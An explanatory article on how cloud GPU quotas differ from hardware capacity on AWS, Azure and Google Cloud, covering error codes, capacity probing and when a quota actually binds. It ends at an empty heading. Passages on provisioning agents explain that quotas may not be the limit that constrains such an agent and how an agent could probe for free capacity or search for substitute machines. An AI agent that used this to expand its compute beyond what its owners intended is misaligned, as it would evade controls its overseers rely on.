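# GPU Shortages and Cloud Quotas: When Hardware, Not Account Policy, Limits Provisioning

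## Cloud quotas and the hardware behind them

Cloud providers rent out computers over the internet, and the three largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A cloud quota is the most of a given resource that a provider permits one account to run. Many customers now want machines with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. To get one, a customer needs a quota large enough to cover the machine, and the provider needs capacity, meaning physical machines of that type that are free in a given place at that moment. Since 2023, GPUs have often been so scarce that customers with enough quota still could not get the machine.

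### Renting a GPU machine

Cloud customers rent instances, each of which is all or part of a physical server and behaves like a separate computer. Providers sell instances only in fixed configurations, called instance types. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5 instances* lists the p5.48xlarge with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, 2 TiB of memory and 192 virtual CPUs (vCPUs). A vCPU is a share of an ordinary processor, typically one of the two threads that a processor core can run at once. The smaller p5.4xlarge has one H100, 256 GiB of memory and 16 vCPUs. There is no H100 type between the two, so a customer who wants four H100s must rent four small instances or one large one with four GPUs to spare. The large instance also has fast direct links between its GPUs, which single-GPU instances cannot have. These links matter when one job has to run across several GPUs.

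The customer also chooses a location. A region is a geographic area with data centres, and a zone is a separate part of it with its own stock of machines. AWS states that each of its regions has at least three zones; the Ohio region, us-east-2, has us-east-2a, us-east-2b and us-east-2c. This geography matters for GPUs because it divides the provider's stock into many small pools. An idle machine in Oregon cannot fill a request for Ohio. Some zones do not offer a given instance type at all, and AWS returns a different error for this than for a shortage. Others have no room to expand, and AWS may prevent customers who have no instances there from launching any. AWS's *Regions and Zones* recommends letting AWS choose the zone for a first launch, because AWS can take available capacity into account.

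An on-demand instance, the ordinary kind of rental, starts on request at a listed price, with no prior commitment. AWS bills it by the second, with a one-minute minimum. A spot instance runs on spare capacity, at a discount of up to 90 per cent off the on-demand price according to AWS's *Best practices for Amazon EC2 Spot*. The provider can take it back at short notice, which on AWS is two minutes, so it suits work that can stop and resume, such as batch jobs. When a zone has no free capacity, an on-demand request fails with an error, whereas a spot request stays open and retries until a machine is available, according to AWS's *Spot Instances*.

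Programs can order machines without a person clicking anything, because providers accept orders through an API, the interface by which one program gives instructions to another. On AWS, a program calls RunInstances and specifies the instance type, the minimum and maximum number of instances it will accept and, optionally, the zone. If the credentials are valid and the machines are available, the instances start. Companies have long used API calls to add servers when traffic rises and remove them when it falls. A faulty script can also use these calls to order five hundred machines instead of five.

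### What quotas are for

Google Cloud has three kinds of quota. Allocation quotas cap how much of a resource a customer can hold, rate quotas cap how fast the customer can use it, and concurrent quotas cap how many operations can run at once. A limit on GPUs is an allocation quota, and "quota" means that kind from here on. Providers usually set it per region and per machine family. A request that would put the account over its quota fails, and the customer can either give up some machines or ask for more quota.

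Quotas exist partly to protect the customer. AWS's *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* describes them as "operational guardrails" against accidentally starting more than the customer needs. AWS's *Service Limits* (2020) also mentions malicious actions intended to increase the customer's bill, which someone with stolen credentials can do quickly on expensive machines. A quota limits how many machines the thief can run at once but not for how long, so it slows the loss without limiting the total.

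Quotas also protect providers and their other customers. Google uses them to prevent one customer's unforeseen spike from overloading a shared service. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning* lists preventing budget overruns due to fraud and honouring Azure's capacity constraints as reasons for quotas. Quotas therefore have some connection to the hardware, because a provider that let every account run ten thousand GPUs would invite requests it could not meet.

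The starting quota for GPUs is often zero. By default, AWS's European Sovereign Cloud lets a new account run 5 vCPUs' worth of standard machines and none from the P family, which includes the H100 machines above. Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China also lists a starting quota of zero cores for GPU families in Azure Machine Learning. A new customer therefore has to request a quota increase before the supply of available hardware matters.

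Automated systems evaluate most quota increase requests at Google. Google does not publish the exact criteria but says that they include the availability of resources and how long the customer has used Google Cloud. It may also ask for payment in advance. Customers can automate their requests too. *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant* (Jamison, 2026) gives startups a prompt that an AI assistant can use to find the right quota code and write the command that requests the increase. The increase is free, since AWS (2018) told customers that it charges only for what they launch, so a larger quota is no evidence that the provider has set hardware aside. At most, the provider checked its stock when it approved the request, and that stock may have changed by the time the customer uses the quota, possibly months later.

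### How providers count GPUs

AWS measures quotas for its GPU instances in vCPUs rather than GPUs. It began to introduce this method in September 2019, when it announced a handful of limits for groups of instance families, including one for the P family (AWS, 2019). A running p5.48xlarge has eight H100 GPUs but uses 192 units of the P quota because it has 192 vCPUs.

Suppose an account has a P quota of 192 vCPUs in the Ohio region. One p5.48xlarge, which has eight H100s, uses all of it, and a request for a second fails. The customer could instead run twelve p5.4xlarge machines, which have 16 vCPUs and one H100 each, and get twelve H100s. A quota of 64 would allow four of these small machines but no large one. The customer could also use the 192 vCPUs for a single p6-b200.48xlarge, which has Nvidia's newer and faster B200 GPUs and which AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*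 also counts at 192 vCPUs. This flexibility is convenient for customers who want to try several types, as AWS says, but it makes the quota hard to read as a limit on computing power, because the same quota can allow different numbers and generations of GPUs.

The quota also applies to only one region. An account with a quota of 192 units in each of three regions can run three of the large machines, if each region has one free.

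Azure also counts vCPUs, but in two tiers. According to Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas*, a new machine has to fit within both the quota for its size family and the total for the region, so a customer with plenty of GPU quota can still hit the regional total because of ordinary servers running elsewhere in the account. Google Cloud counts the GPUs themselves, by model in each region, so an H100 machine there requires no CPU quota. New Google Cloud accounts also have a total GPU quota across all regions.

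| Provider | Unit for GPU machines | Where the limit applies | What uses it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | vCPUs, pooled across the P family | Each region | Running instances; capacity reservations, even unused |
| Microsoft (Azure) | vCPUs, per size family and in total | Each region | All machines, including deallocated ones |
| Google Cloud | GPUs, per model | Each region, plus a total across regions | Running instances; reservations |

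The last column matters when a customer stops a GPU machine. AWS returns the quota at once, but on Azure the machine still counts against the quota until the customer deletes it, even though someone else may already be using the hardware it ran on.

Google also offers no standard quota, the kind that covers ordinary on-demand use, for machines with H200, B200, GB200 and GB300 GPUs. It lists only a quota for customers who sign a commitment and one for preemptible machines, which Google can take back. Customers therefore cannot get a standard quota for these GPUs and then hope an on-demand machine is available when they need it.

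### Capacity

Cloud providers openly distinguish quota from capacity. Microsoft writes, "Azure checks quota and capacity separately," and warns that a deployment can fail despite sufficient quota if the region or zone lacks the hardware. Google likewise writes, "Quotas don't guarantee that resources are always available." In Google's example, a customer has quota for the whole region us-central1 but cannot start a machine in the zone us-central1-a because that zone is depleted. The same customer might succeed in another zone, us-central1-f.

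Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas for hub resources (classic)* describes a quota as "a credit limit, not a capacity guarantee". A bank can raise a customer's credit limit without checking whether a shop has the goods in stock, and the higher limit doesn't help the customer if the shop has none.

AWS builds the same distinction into the call that starts machines. In AWS's *RunInstances*, both the minimum and the maximum number of instances must lie between one and the account's quota for that type. What happens within those bounds depends on the zone. Take an account with quota for ten machines of some type, none of them running yet, and a zone with six free:

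- A request for at least four and at most ten brings six, the largest number the zone can supply.
- A request for at least ten brings none, because AWS will not launch fewer than the minimum.
- A request for eleven is over the quota, and would be even if the zone had a hundred free.

The quota is the same in all three cases, but it limits provisioning only in the last. In the first two, the limit is the zone's stock, so a higher quota would not have provided any more machines.

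Quota is also much easier to check than available hardware. A customer can look it up in a console or with a single command; Azure's command prints current usage next to the limit for each machine family. Those figures don't include the number of idle machines in the zone, which changes as other customers start and stop their own. Two identical requests made an hour apart can therefore have different results even if the account hasn't changed. The failed request returns an insufficient-capacity error, which each provider names differently. A customer who needs certainty has to pay for a capacity reservation, which sets hardware aside whether or not the customer uses it.

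### Agents that start machines

This matters for AI safety because the program requesting machines may now be a provisioning agent, an AI agent with credentials that let it start, stop or buy cloud machines. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. It recommends least privilege and hard constraints that agents cannot override. People who write about provisioning agents often count cloud quotas as such a constraint, but a hardware shortage may be what actually limits the agent. Philogene (2026), in *AI Agents Provisioning Infrastructure*, lists "hard budget and quota guardrails" among four controls that make it safe to let an agent provision infrastructure.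 Qovery, the company Philogene runs, names AWS and Google Cloud quotas among the preventive controls underneath the others, though it sells a platform for this purpose and so has an interest in how the controls are described. Suppose an agent has quota for a hundred GPUs but never gets more than eight, because the zone never has more than eight free. Its owner may credit the quota with keeping the agent small, even though the quota would have allowed twelve times as many GPUs.

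## Insufficient-capacity errors and what they reveal

The error code a provider returns when a launch fails is usually the customer's best evidence of which limit stopped the request. Some codes point to a single limit, but others cover several causes, and a capacity error can appear even when the zone has idle GPUs.

### From request to running machine

Suppose a program asks AWS for one p5.48xlarge, the machine with eight H100 GPUs, in the zone us-east-2a. If the program's credentials lack permission to launch instances, the call fails with the code UnauthorizedOperation. The program can test this beforehand with a dry run, which checks the permissions without making the request and returns DryRunOperation if they are sufficient. A permissions check can't show whether the zone has a machine free, so *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* overstates the result when it says that the request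 "would have succeeded".

The request must also fit within the quota, or AWS returns VcpuLimitExceeded.

The provider also has to find a server with room for the machine. *Protean* (2020), a paper from Microsoft, describes the service that does this for Azure. One copy of the service covers a whole zone of 10,000 to 100,000 servers and applies a set of rules to meet many constraints at once. *Kerveros*, a paper on the Azure system that decides whether to accept new requests, points out that hardware can become unavailable, existing customers may add machines, and others may claim machines they reserved earlier. The system therefore has to estimate how much capacity is available to new customers, and Azure may reject a request while some servers are still idle.

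Once the provider has found a server, it prepares the machine. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine instance lifecycle* lists the stages: PROVISIONING while Google allocates the resources, STAGING while it prepares the machine for its first boot, and RUNNING after that.

The providers only partly document the order of these steps. *Ding-Dong Ditch* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that on AWS and Azure a spot request must pass a capacity check before provisioning begins. On Google Cloud, a machine that customers can queue for can enter PROVISIONING only when both the hardware and enough quota are available. For ordinary on-demand launches, the providers' guides to launch errors don't specify whether the quota check or the search for hardware comes first.

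A request can exceed the customer's quota and also target a zone with no available hardware, yet return only one error. A customer who gets VcpuLimitExceeded and waits a week for more quota may then get a capacity error. After a capacity error, the customer can look up the quota, and if the request fits within it, the hardware was the obstacle.

### Quota errors and capacity errors

| Provider | Request exceeds the quota | No suitable hardware is free | Machine type not offered there, or closed to this customer |
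|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | VcpuLimitExceeded, InstanceLimitExceeded | InsufficientInstanceCapacity; UnfulfillableCapacity for spot | Unsupported |
| Google Cloud | "Quota … exceeded", with the quota's name | ZONE_RESOURCE_POOL_EXHAUSTED and variants | The reason code configuration_availability |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Quota exceeded | AllocationFailed, ZonalAllocationFailed, sometimes SkuNotAvailable | SkuNotAvailable |

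Software that has to tell a quota problem from a shortage needs to check the specific error code, because AWS's division into client and server errors doesn't reliably separate the two. Client errors usually stem from something the customer did, and server errors from a problem on AWS's side. The quota error VcpuLimitExceeded is a client error and the shortage error InsufficientInstanceCapacity is a server error. But UnfulfillableCapacity, a shortage of spot machines, is also a client error, and RequestLimitExceeded, a cap on how often an account may call the API, is also a server error.

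Google's quota errors give the name of the quota and its limit. Google Cloud's *GPU quota errors* lists GPUS_ALL_REGIONS for the total across regions and GPUS_PER_GPU_FAMILY for one region, and warns that the console may show the generic name GPUS_PER_GPU_FAMILY instead of the specific quota the customer needs to raise. The capacity errors are more informative. ZONE_RESOURCE_POOL_EXHAUSTED_WITH_DETAILS includes reason codes such as gpu_availability or memory_availability, and lists any other zones in the region that could take the request at that moment. REGION_RESOURCE_POOL_EXHAUSTED_WITH_DETAILS means that every zone that Google evaluated in the region lacked capacity. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot resource availability errors* states that a quota increase doesn't resolve these errors.

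The reason code configuration_availability is an exception in this group. It means the zone doesn't support the requested combination of hardware, so the same request will fail however long the customer waits.

On Azure, AllocationFailed means that Microsoft couldn't place the machine in the region, and ZonalAllocationFailed means the same for a single zone. OverconstrainedAllocationRequest and OverconstrainedZonalAllocationRequest mean that no available hardware meets all the conditions in the customer's request.

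Providers can also return capacity errors when they have not run out of machines. On 20 October 2025, customers in AWS's Northern Virginia region received insufficient-capacity errors because of a software fault. AWS's launch system keeps a lease on each physical server, a record that it has to renew every few minutes, and it doesn't consider servers without a lease for new launches. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a failed database connection let these leases lapse over more than two hours. Instances already running on the affected servers continued normally, but the launch system could not place new ones there. AWS restored the last of the leases at 5:28 a.m., about three hours after it repaired the database connection. Many launches then failed with "request limit exceeded" instead, because AWS was deliberately slowing requests.

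### SkuNotAvailable

Azure's SkuNotAvailable error is easy to confuse with a quota error, and it doesn't always mean a shortage. A SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is Microsoft's term for a specific product, such as a machine size. The error can mean that Azure doesn't offer the size in that region or zone, that the customer's type of contract doesn't include it, or that Azure has temporarily run out.

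Microsoft's *Quota operations guide* describes restrictions that depend on the customer's contract and apply regardless of quota. Trial and student accounts face more of them than large enterprises do. A customer can have enough quota for a machine size and still be unable to start one until Microsoft grants access, and Microsoft does not guarantee how quickly it will do so. The guide gives managing data-centre resources as one reason for the restrictions, so they partly serve to ration hardware, even though customers experience them as account policy.

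An ordinary shortage can produce the same code. In *Cannot create VM of any type. SkuNotAvailable westeurope*, Kusek (2025) reported that every machine size he tried in Azure's West Europe region failed, even though he had spare quota and Azure's list showed no restrictions on those sizes. The same sizes worked in North Europe, and the error message mentioned "Capacity Restrictions". This is one user's account and concerns ordinary servers, but it shows how a customer can interpret the code by looking up the size in Azure's list. The entry NotAvailableForSubscription means the customer has to request access and waiting won't help. If the list shows no restriction, a shortage is the likelier cause.

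Customers who describe their machines in a template, a file that Azure reads and builds from, may not see the code at first. Azure rejects the deployment before it starts and reports the error as InvalidTemplateDeployment, according to Microsoft's *Resolve errors for SKU not available*. The failure doesn't appear in the deployment history, so customers have to look in the activity log.

### Why a request can fail while GPUs are free

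A GPU machine also needs processors, memory and often disks, all available in the same zone. Google Cloud gives the example of an a2-highgpu-2g with two Local SSDs, which are fast disks inside the server. The request needs two Nvidia A100 GPUs, 24 vCPUs on a particular Intel processor, 170 GB of memory and the two SSDs, and it fails if the zone is short of any of these. If the zone had plenty of A100s but no free Local SSDs, the capacity error would include the reason local_ssd_availability, and a customer who can use another kind of disk could still get the GPUs.

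The GPUs for a single machine also have to be free on the same server. Eight servers with one free H100 each cannot host a machine that needs eight H100s. Google recommends smaller machine types during a shortage because they fit onto servers with little room left.

GPUs may be idle but set aside for another kind of rental. Google and Azure each have separate pools for on-demand and spot machines. On Azure, a machine size can be available on demand while its spot pool is empty.

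Placement conditions further reduce the number of machines that can fill a request. Customers who run one job across many machines often want them close together, because short connections reduce delay. AWS, Google and Azure all let customers request this, and all three warn that it makes capacity errors more likely. According to Microsoft, Azure divides the servers in its data centres into clusters and normally tries several clusters for each request. Some conditions can force it to try only one cluster, including a proximity placement group, which keeps machines in the same data centre. If that cluster is full, the request fails even if others have room. The request can also fail when the cluster's free servers don't support the requested machine size. Azure picks the data centre when the first machine in the group starts, so Microsoft advises starting with the machine that is hardest to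 place.

### All or nothing, or as many as possible

A large request can fail in a zone that could have filled most of it. On AWS, the minimum count described earlier determines whether the customer gets the available machines or none. Google has a similar setting for bulk requests, but the minimum defaults to the full number requested. With that default, a customer who asks for ten machines in a zone with six free gets none, and Google doesn't queue or retry the request.

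With Google's managed instance groups, the customer sets a target size, and Google starts as many machines as it can, records an error for each missing one, and keeps trying to start the rest. If the target is ten and six machines are free, the group starts with six and adds the other four as capacity becomes available. This suits a website, which can run on six servers until the rest arrive. If a training job needs all ten, the customer pays for six idle machines while it waits. When an AI agent sets the target, the group can grow hours later without another request from the agent, so the agent's owner can't judge the group's eventual size from the machines running now.

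The errors that Google records for these groups understate the shortage. A group that covers a whole region can reach its target number of machines by creating them in other zones or by using substitute machine types from a list the customer provides. When it does, Google Cloud logs no capacity error, even though the customer's first choice was unavailable.

### What the providers advise

AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* suggests four responses to InsufficientInstanceCapacity. Each one lets AWS consider machines that the failed request had excluded:

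- Wait a few minutes and try again. This brings in machines that other customers have released in the meantime.
- Ask for fewer machines. AWS's example is to replace one request for 15 with three requests for 5, or fifteen requests for 1. A zone with four machines free can fill four of the single requests but none of the larger ones.
- Leave out the zone, so that AWS can use any zone in the region.
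- Ask for a different instance type, which opens up a different stock of hardware.

AWS's software may already have retried the request by the time the customer sees the error. The sample message in AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InsufficientInstanceCapacity errors* includes "reached max retries: 4". Leaving the zone out of the request works only in the default network that AWS sets up for each account. Customers with their own network have to choose a subnet in another zone.

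Google and Microsoft give much the same advice. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting resource availability errors* ranks its suggestions by how much they disrupt the customer's work, from trying later to changing the location, then the machine, and finally the kind of rental. Google's newer guide also warns customers who split an order into smaller requests not to send them all to the same exhausted zone at once. Microsoft adds that customers can drop optional features, such as faster networking or special disks, that limit where Azure can place a machine. Azure's error messages sometimes list other sizes or zones to try.

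The later steps cause problems for GPU users. A different instance type usually means a different GPU, which may have too little memory for the job, and machines in separate zones are too far apart for work that depends on fast links. Quotas also apply per region, so a customer who leaves Ohio to escape a shortage may find that the account has a quota of zero in Oregon.

Software can carry out these steps automatically. Azure offers Node Auto Provisioning to customers who use Kubernetes, a system that spreads applications over a group of machines. According to Microsoft's *Navigating Capacity Challenges on AKS with Node Auto Provisioning* (2025), after a capacity error the feature checks whether the work fits on machines that are already running. It then searches the other machine sizes the customer has allowed and starts a suitable one, returning an error only if none is available. Microsoft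 encourages customers to allow a broad range of sizes and advises those who need strict control over sizes to avoid the feature. A provisioning agent could run the same kind of search, and a shortage of one GPU type would then delay it only until it found a substitute that its permissions and quotas allowed.

### What a customer can learn in advance

Sharma (2026), in *Azure VM Provisioning Failure Due to Real-Time Capacity Constraints (SkuNotAvailable Issue)*, described an automated system that checked whether Azure offered a virtual machine size, built the network for it and then requested the machine. The request often failed two or three minutes after the user had started the process, leaving a network that someone had to clean up. A Microsoft moderator replied that no Azure API shows real-time capacity before deployment and that this is known behaviour of the platform.

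The list that Sharma's system consulted shows which sizes a customer is eligible to use, but it is easily mistaken for a list of what is in stock. *A practical guide to Azure VM SKU eligibility and zonal support monitoring* (rmmartins, 2025), written by a Microsoft employee, includes a program that reads this list and prints "AVAILABLE" under the heading "Azure VM SKU Capacity Monitor". The guide explains that "AVAILABLE" means only that Azure has not restricted the size, and that a launch may still fail.

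AWS, Azure and Google all publish availability scores for spot machines, but these scores do not cover on-demand machines. AWS and Azure offer a Spot Placement Score, a whole number that reflects current availability. Google offers an obtainability score, which estimates the likelihood of getting a machine. Google warns that its score does not guarantee or reserve a machine, and advises customers to submit their request as soon as they have checked the score.

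The surest way to check for capacity is to request the hardware. The moderator who answered Sharma suggested trying to create a capacity reservation before building anything, since a refusal then comes early and leaves nothing to clean up. If the reservation succeeds, the customer holds the machine and starts paying for it. AWS notes that reservations and launches fail for the same two reasons, too little capacity or too little quota. When a launch fails on Google, the error may list the zones that have capacity.

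### Probing for spare capacity

Kim and colleagues used the capacity check that comes before provisioning to measure availability. Their program requests a spot machine. If the provider refuses, that machine type is in short supply at that moment. If the provider accepts, the program cancels immediately, before the machine starts running and the main charges begin. The method is called Ding-Dong Ditch, after the children's prank of ringing a doorbell and running away.

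A single request can only be accepted or refused, so every three minutes the program sends ten requests for each machine type and counts how many the provider accepts. Kim and colleagues calculate three quantities from these counts. If the provider accepts S of N requests, the success rate is S/N. The unfulfilled ratio is the share of requests refused over a longer period, and the contiguous unfulfilled time is the time since the provider last accepted all N. Suppose the provider accepts 10, 7, 4 and 4 requests in four successive rounds. After the fourth round, the success rate is 0.4, the unfulfilled ratio over the four rounds is 15/40, or 0.375, and the contiguous unfulfilled time is nine minutes.

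The researchers tested the method by comparing its results with pools of real spot machines that they kept running. They ran six 24-hour experiments between December 2024 and March 2026, four on AWS and two on Azure, covering 68 machine types and 336,033 requests in total. The number of accepted requests equalled the number of running machines at 77 per cent of the measurement points on AWS and 89 per cent on Azure. In nearly all the mismatches, more machines were running than the provider would newly start. Accepted requests exceeded running machines at only 0.56 per cent of points on AWS and 0.30 per cent on Azure.

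Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that a shortage affects new requests before it affects running machines. An accepted request is therefore strong evidence that the type is available, but a refusal doesn't mean that customers are about to lose the machines they have. The refusal still matters most to someone who wants to start a new machine.

The counts also helped to predict shortages. The best models forecast whether a full pool of ten would remain available, with a score of about 0.90 three minutes ahead and 0.85 an hour ahead, where 1 is perfect. These scores may be too high, because the researchers split the data at random, so similar moments from the same machine type could appear in both the training and test data. In a separate simulation, they tested the predictor only on machine types it had not seen. Holding back new jobs when it forecast a shortage reduced lost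 computation by 27 per cent with a three-minute forecast and by up to 46 per cent with a fifteen-minute one, though machines stood idle during false alarms.

Probing cost about 1/250 as much as keeping the machines running, but it gives only a minimum for the available stock. Ten accepted requests show that at least ten machines were free, not how many more there were. Results for spot machines also don't apply directly to on-demand machines, which can draw on a different pool.

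The method uses only the ordinary API calls for starting and cancelling machines, so a provisioning agent with permission to make those calls could use it to find out where capacity is free. The provider's limits on how often an account may call the API would slow the agent down. Kim and colleagues probed no more than once every three minutes because of these limits. They also caution that probing on a much larger scale might change the availability being measured.

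## What it means for a quota not to bind

A quota binds on a request if raising the quota alone would get the customer more machines. Otherwise, it is nonbinding. The same test works for the other limits, including the provider's hardware and the customer's budget.

### The smallest of four numbers

Suppose a customer will accept fewer machines than it asked for. The number it can get is the smallest of four numbers:

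machines granted = min(machines requested, quota left, machines free, machines affordable)

All four have to be in the same unit, so a quota in vCPUs needs converting to whole machines. An account with 700 unused vCPUs can start three p5.48xlarge machines, which use 192 vCPUs each, leaving 124. Raising the quota by 60 would still allow only three.

The number of affordable machines depends on how long they will run. A budget for 240 machine-hours covers ten machines for a day or one machine for ten days.

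A customer's remaining quota may be the smallest of the amounts left under several limits. In an example from Google Cloud, a customer has 48 vCPUs left in one region but only 32 left under a cap on all regions together, so the customer can launch only 32. The regional quota doesn't bind here, even if the region has plenty of hardware. In Microsoft's sample output for Azure, an account has used 8 of its 100 vCPUs for one machine family but 29 of its 100 for the whole region, so it can add 71 vCPUs of that family, not 92.

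Whether a customer gets all the machines the quota allows also depends on how they request them, because Google Cloud and AWS both reject a request that would exceed the quota, even if part of it would fit. A customer who doesn't know how much quota is left can request one machine at a time.

Some jobs can't run unless they get all the machines they need. The customer then gets the full number if it is no larger than any of the other three numbers, and otherwise gets nothing. If a job needs ten machines and six are free, freeing a seventh makes no difference, because the job would still be three short.

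### Shadow prices

In optimisation, the shadow price of a limit is the gain in the best achievable result from loosening the limit by one unit. In an example from Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022), raising a limit from 5 to 6 lifts the best result from 8 to 10, so the shadow price is 2. For a cloud customer who accepts partial fulfilment, the result is the number of machines granted, and each unit of quota permits one more machine.

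Let Q be the remaining quota and M the smallest of the other three numbers. The customer gets min(Q, M) machines. If Q is less than M, one more unit of quota brings one more machine, so the shadow price is one. If Q is at least M, the customer gets M machines with or without the extra unit, so the shadow price is zero. A nonbinding quota therefore has a shadow price of zero.

*Azure capacity planning* (rmmartins, 2025) gives an example that shows how one limit can hide another. A customer with a quota of 300 vCPUs fails to start 100 D8as_v5 machines in the East US 2 region. Support finds that the quota is fine but the region has none of these machines free. As rmmartins points out, a quota of 1,000 would not have helped. But the quota was also too small for the request, because each machine has eight vCPUs and 300 vCPUs cover only 37 machines. If 50 had been free, the quota would have been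 the binding limit, and raising it to 1,000 would have let the customer start 13 more.

### An account with 768 vCPUs

Suppose an AWS account has a P-family quota of 768 vCPUs in the Ohio region and nothing running. Each p5.48xlarge machine uses 192 vCPUs, so the quota covers four. The customer wants ten machines and can pay for them, but will accept fewer and keeps each request within the quota. Doubling the quota to 1,536 vCPUs would raise the limit to eight machines.

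| Machines free | Granted with 768 vCPUs | Granted with 1,536 vCPUs | Gain from one more machine's worth of quota | Gain from one more free machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

With one machine free, capacity is the binding limit. Doubling the quota only increases the unused part, from three machines' worth to seven.

If four machines are free, the customer runs out of quota and hardware at the same time. Raising only one of these limits doesn't provide another machine, but raising both by one provides a fifth. Textbooks often call a limit binding whenever it is fully used, which would make both limits binding in this case. Under the test used here, neither binds on its own. The customer could easily conclude from its used-up quota that it needs a larger one, but a larger quota alone would not get it another machine.

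If ten machines are free, the quota binds, and doubling it from four machines to eight brings four more. The quota still binds at eight. Its shadow price stays at one until the quota reaches 1,920 vCPUs, enough for all ten machines, and then drops to zero. Quadrupling the original quota would therefore bring six extra machines rather than twelve.

If the customer had wanted only two machines, it would have got both whether four or ten were free, so no limit would have been binding.

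### Request, place and moment

The binding limit changes between rows of the table even though the account and its quota stay the same. Describing an account as limited by quota or by capacity is therefore a mistake unless the description also specifies the request, location and time.

GPU availability can differ between zones in the same region. In *Unable to create VM Instance with GPU*, zens had quota for A100 GPUs in a Google region but tried a zone that had none free at the time. Differences between regions can last longer. In *EU Azure Regions Capacity*, Finn (2026) rated Sweden Central and West Europe as constrained in June 2026 and Denmark East as stable. But Denmark East had opened only that March and offered a minimal range of services, so a customer could not necessarily move there.

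The kind of rental also matters. Jamison notes that AWS has separate quotas for on-demand machines, spot machines and Capacity Blocks, a form of scheduled capacity. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* adds that a spot request counts against the spot quota even while it is waiting for hardware. Suppose a customer has enough spot quota for four large GPU machines and has four open requests in a zone with none free. The customer has no machines but has used all its spot quota, so it can't request machines that become free in another zone of the region unless it first cancels waiting requests.

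### Accounts with no GPU quota

If an account's GPU quota is zero, the customer gets no GPUs however many the provider has free. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a Google Cloud customer wanted a single L4 or T4 GPU, but the account's total GPU quota was zero and the console would accept only a new value "between 0 and 0". Google automatically rejected a request made from the command line. Customers on Google's free trial cannot add GPUs or request a quota increase, according to terms quoted in a reply to *Can't create instances with GPUs*.

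For customers with a quota of zero, the quota does limit provisioning, but a lack of capacity may limit it too. If the zone has no free GPUs, raising the quota to one permits a launch, but the launch will fail. The customer can't discover the shortage beforehand by attempting a launch, because it has no quota to launch with.

### Quota in one place and GPUs in another

A customer can have quota only for machines that are unavailable. In *Resource availability for mortals*, stackoverthrow described spending a couple of days trying to start any machine with any GPU on Google Cloud, using a script that tried every region. The types he had quota for were unavailable, he had no quota for the types that were available, and Google automatically declined his requests for more.

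The formula handles this case only if the customer applies it to each location and machine type separately and then adds the results. Suppose a customer has quota for four machines in region A, which has none free, and no quota in region B, which has four free. The customer can get min(4, 0) + min(0, 4), or zero machines. Adding up the quota and the free machines first would wrongly give min(4, 4), or four.

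Both limits bind here, because one more free machine in A would help, and so would one more unit of quota in B. The reply to stackoverthrow suggested a different machine type or zone, which is standard advice for a capacity error. It didn't address his problem, because he had already been refused quota for the available types.

### When a shortage keeps quotas low

The formula treats quota and hardware as separate numbers, but providers may withhold quota because hardware is short. Google considers resource availability when deciding whether to increase a quota, and AWS did something similar before 2023. In *AWS limit increase denied*, a customer reported that AWS had refused an increase for GPU machines because of unprecedented demand, and another reported the same reply in April 2022.

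Microsoft's replies to customers also connect quota decisions to hardware supply. In *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing*, Tim (2025) describes starting with a quota of zero and spending a week asking for ten T4 and A100 GPUs in three US regions. Every request failed. A Microsoft moderator gave high demand and supply-chain problems as possible reasons, but did not establish which one applied to Tim. The moderator also advised customers to request quota one to three months before they need it. Providers also consider factors such as account age, so a refusal alone doesn't show that hardware is short.

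*Why is VM usage being so heavily restricted* (James, 2026) describes a clearer case. James had used none of his quota of 20, but almost every machine size was unavailable to his Azure developer subscription in both UK regions. Microsoft refused him access "due to high demand for virtual machines in this region". His company's production subscriptions could still create the same machines in the same regions. A Microsoft moderator confirmed that a shortage can affect developer subscriptions more than production ones, and suggested a pay-as-you-go subscription instead.

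Permission was the binding limit for James, because a subscription with better access could have had the machines, but hardware was the binding limit for Azure's customers as a whole. Both can be true because a shadow price measures the effect of changing one limit while everything else stays the same. Suppose a zone has four machines free, and ten customers with no quota each want one. If the provider gives quota to one of them, that customer gets a machine. If it gives quota to all ten, four get machines and six get capacity errors. The provider can use quotas to choose which four customers get machines, but not to serve the other six.

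Providers don't necessarily treat customers equally when GPUs are scarce. A reply in *Issues with GPU VM Quota Increase on Azure Startup Founders Program* warns that existing customers may get priority over new subscriptions where GPUs are in high demand. In *How can I get GPU quota?*, an AWS customer complained that his small company could not get quota for a couple of GPU machines in regions where multinationals had quota for thousands of GPUs, and concluded that AWS must have capacity. The difference suggests that customer size affected who got quota, but it doesn't show that AWS had capacity for his company. The multinationals may have been unable to fill their quotas, or AWS may have been keeping its remaining machines for them.

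A shortage could also hold quotas down later. AWS automatically increases on-demand quotas as customers use more, and Google's automatic quota adjuster needs enough usage history to make a prediction. A customer who can't get machines builds up little usage and so may miss these increases.

### Different limits for CPUs and GPUs

One account can reach its quota for standard servers while a shortage stops it from getting GPUs. Suppose the AWS account with 768 vCPUs of P quota also has a quota of 256 vCPUs for standard servers. The customer wants 40 m5.2xlarge servers, with eight vCPUs each, to prepare training data, and four p5.48xlarge servers to train on it. The zone has hundreds of standard servers free but only one p5.48xlarge.

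The customer gets 32 servers and one GPU machine. Raising the standard quota to 320 vCPUs would let the customer launch the other eight servers, but raising the P quota would not make any more GPU machines available. An alert that the account has reached its quota would be accurate, but it would not explain why the training job is short of GPUs.

Ordinary servers can run out too. In *Unable to deploy VM sizes despite approved quota*, a Microsoft moderator replied in April 2026 to Kamran, who had approved quota for three families of ordinary machines in Azure's East US region but could not create them. This is weaker evidence of a shortage than it first appears, because Kamran received messages from Azure both that the size was unavailable and to request quota, and the moderator had not yet ruled out a fault in the portal.

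### Where capacity is the real ceiling

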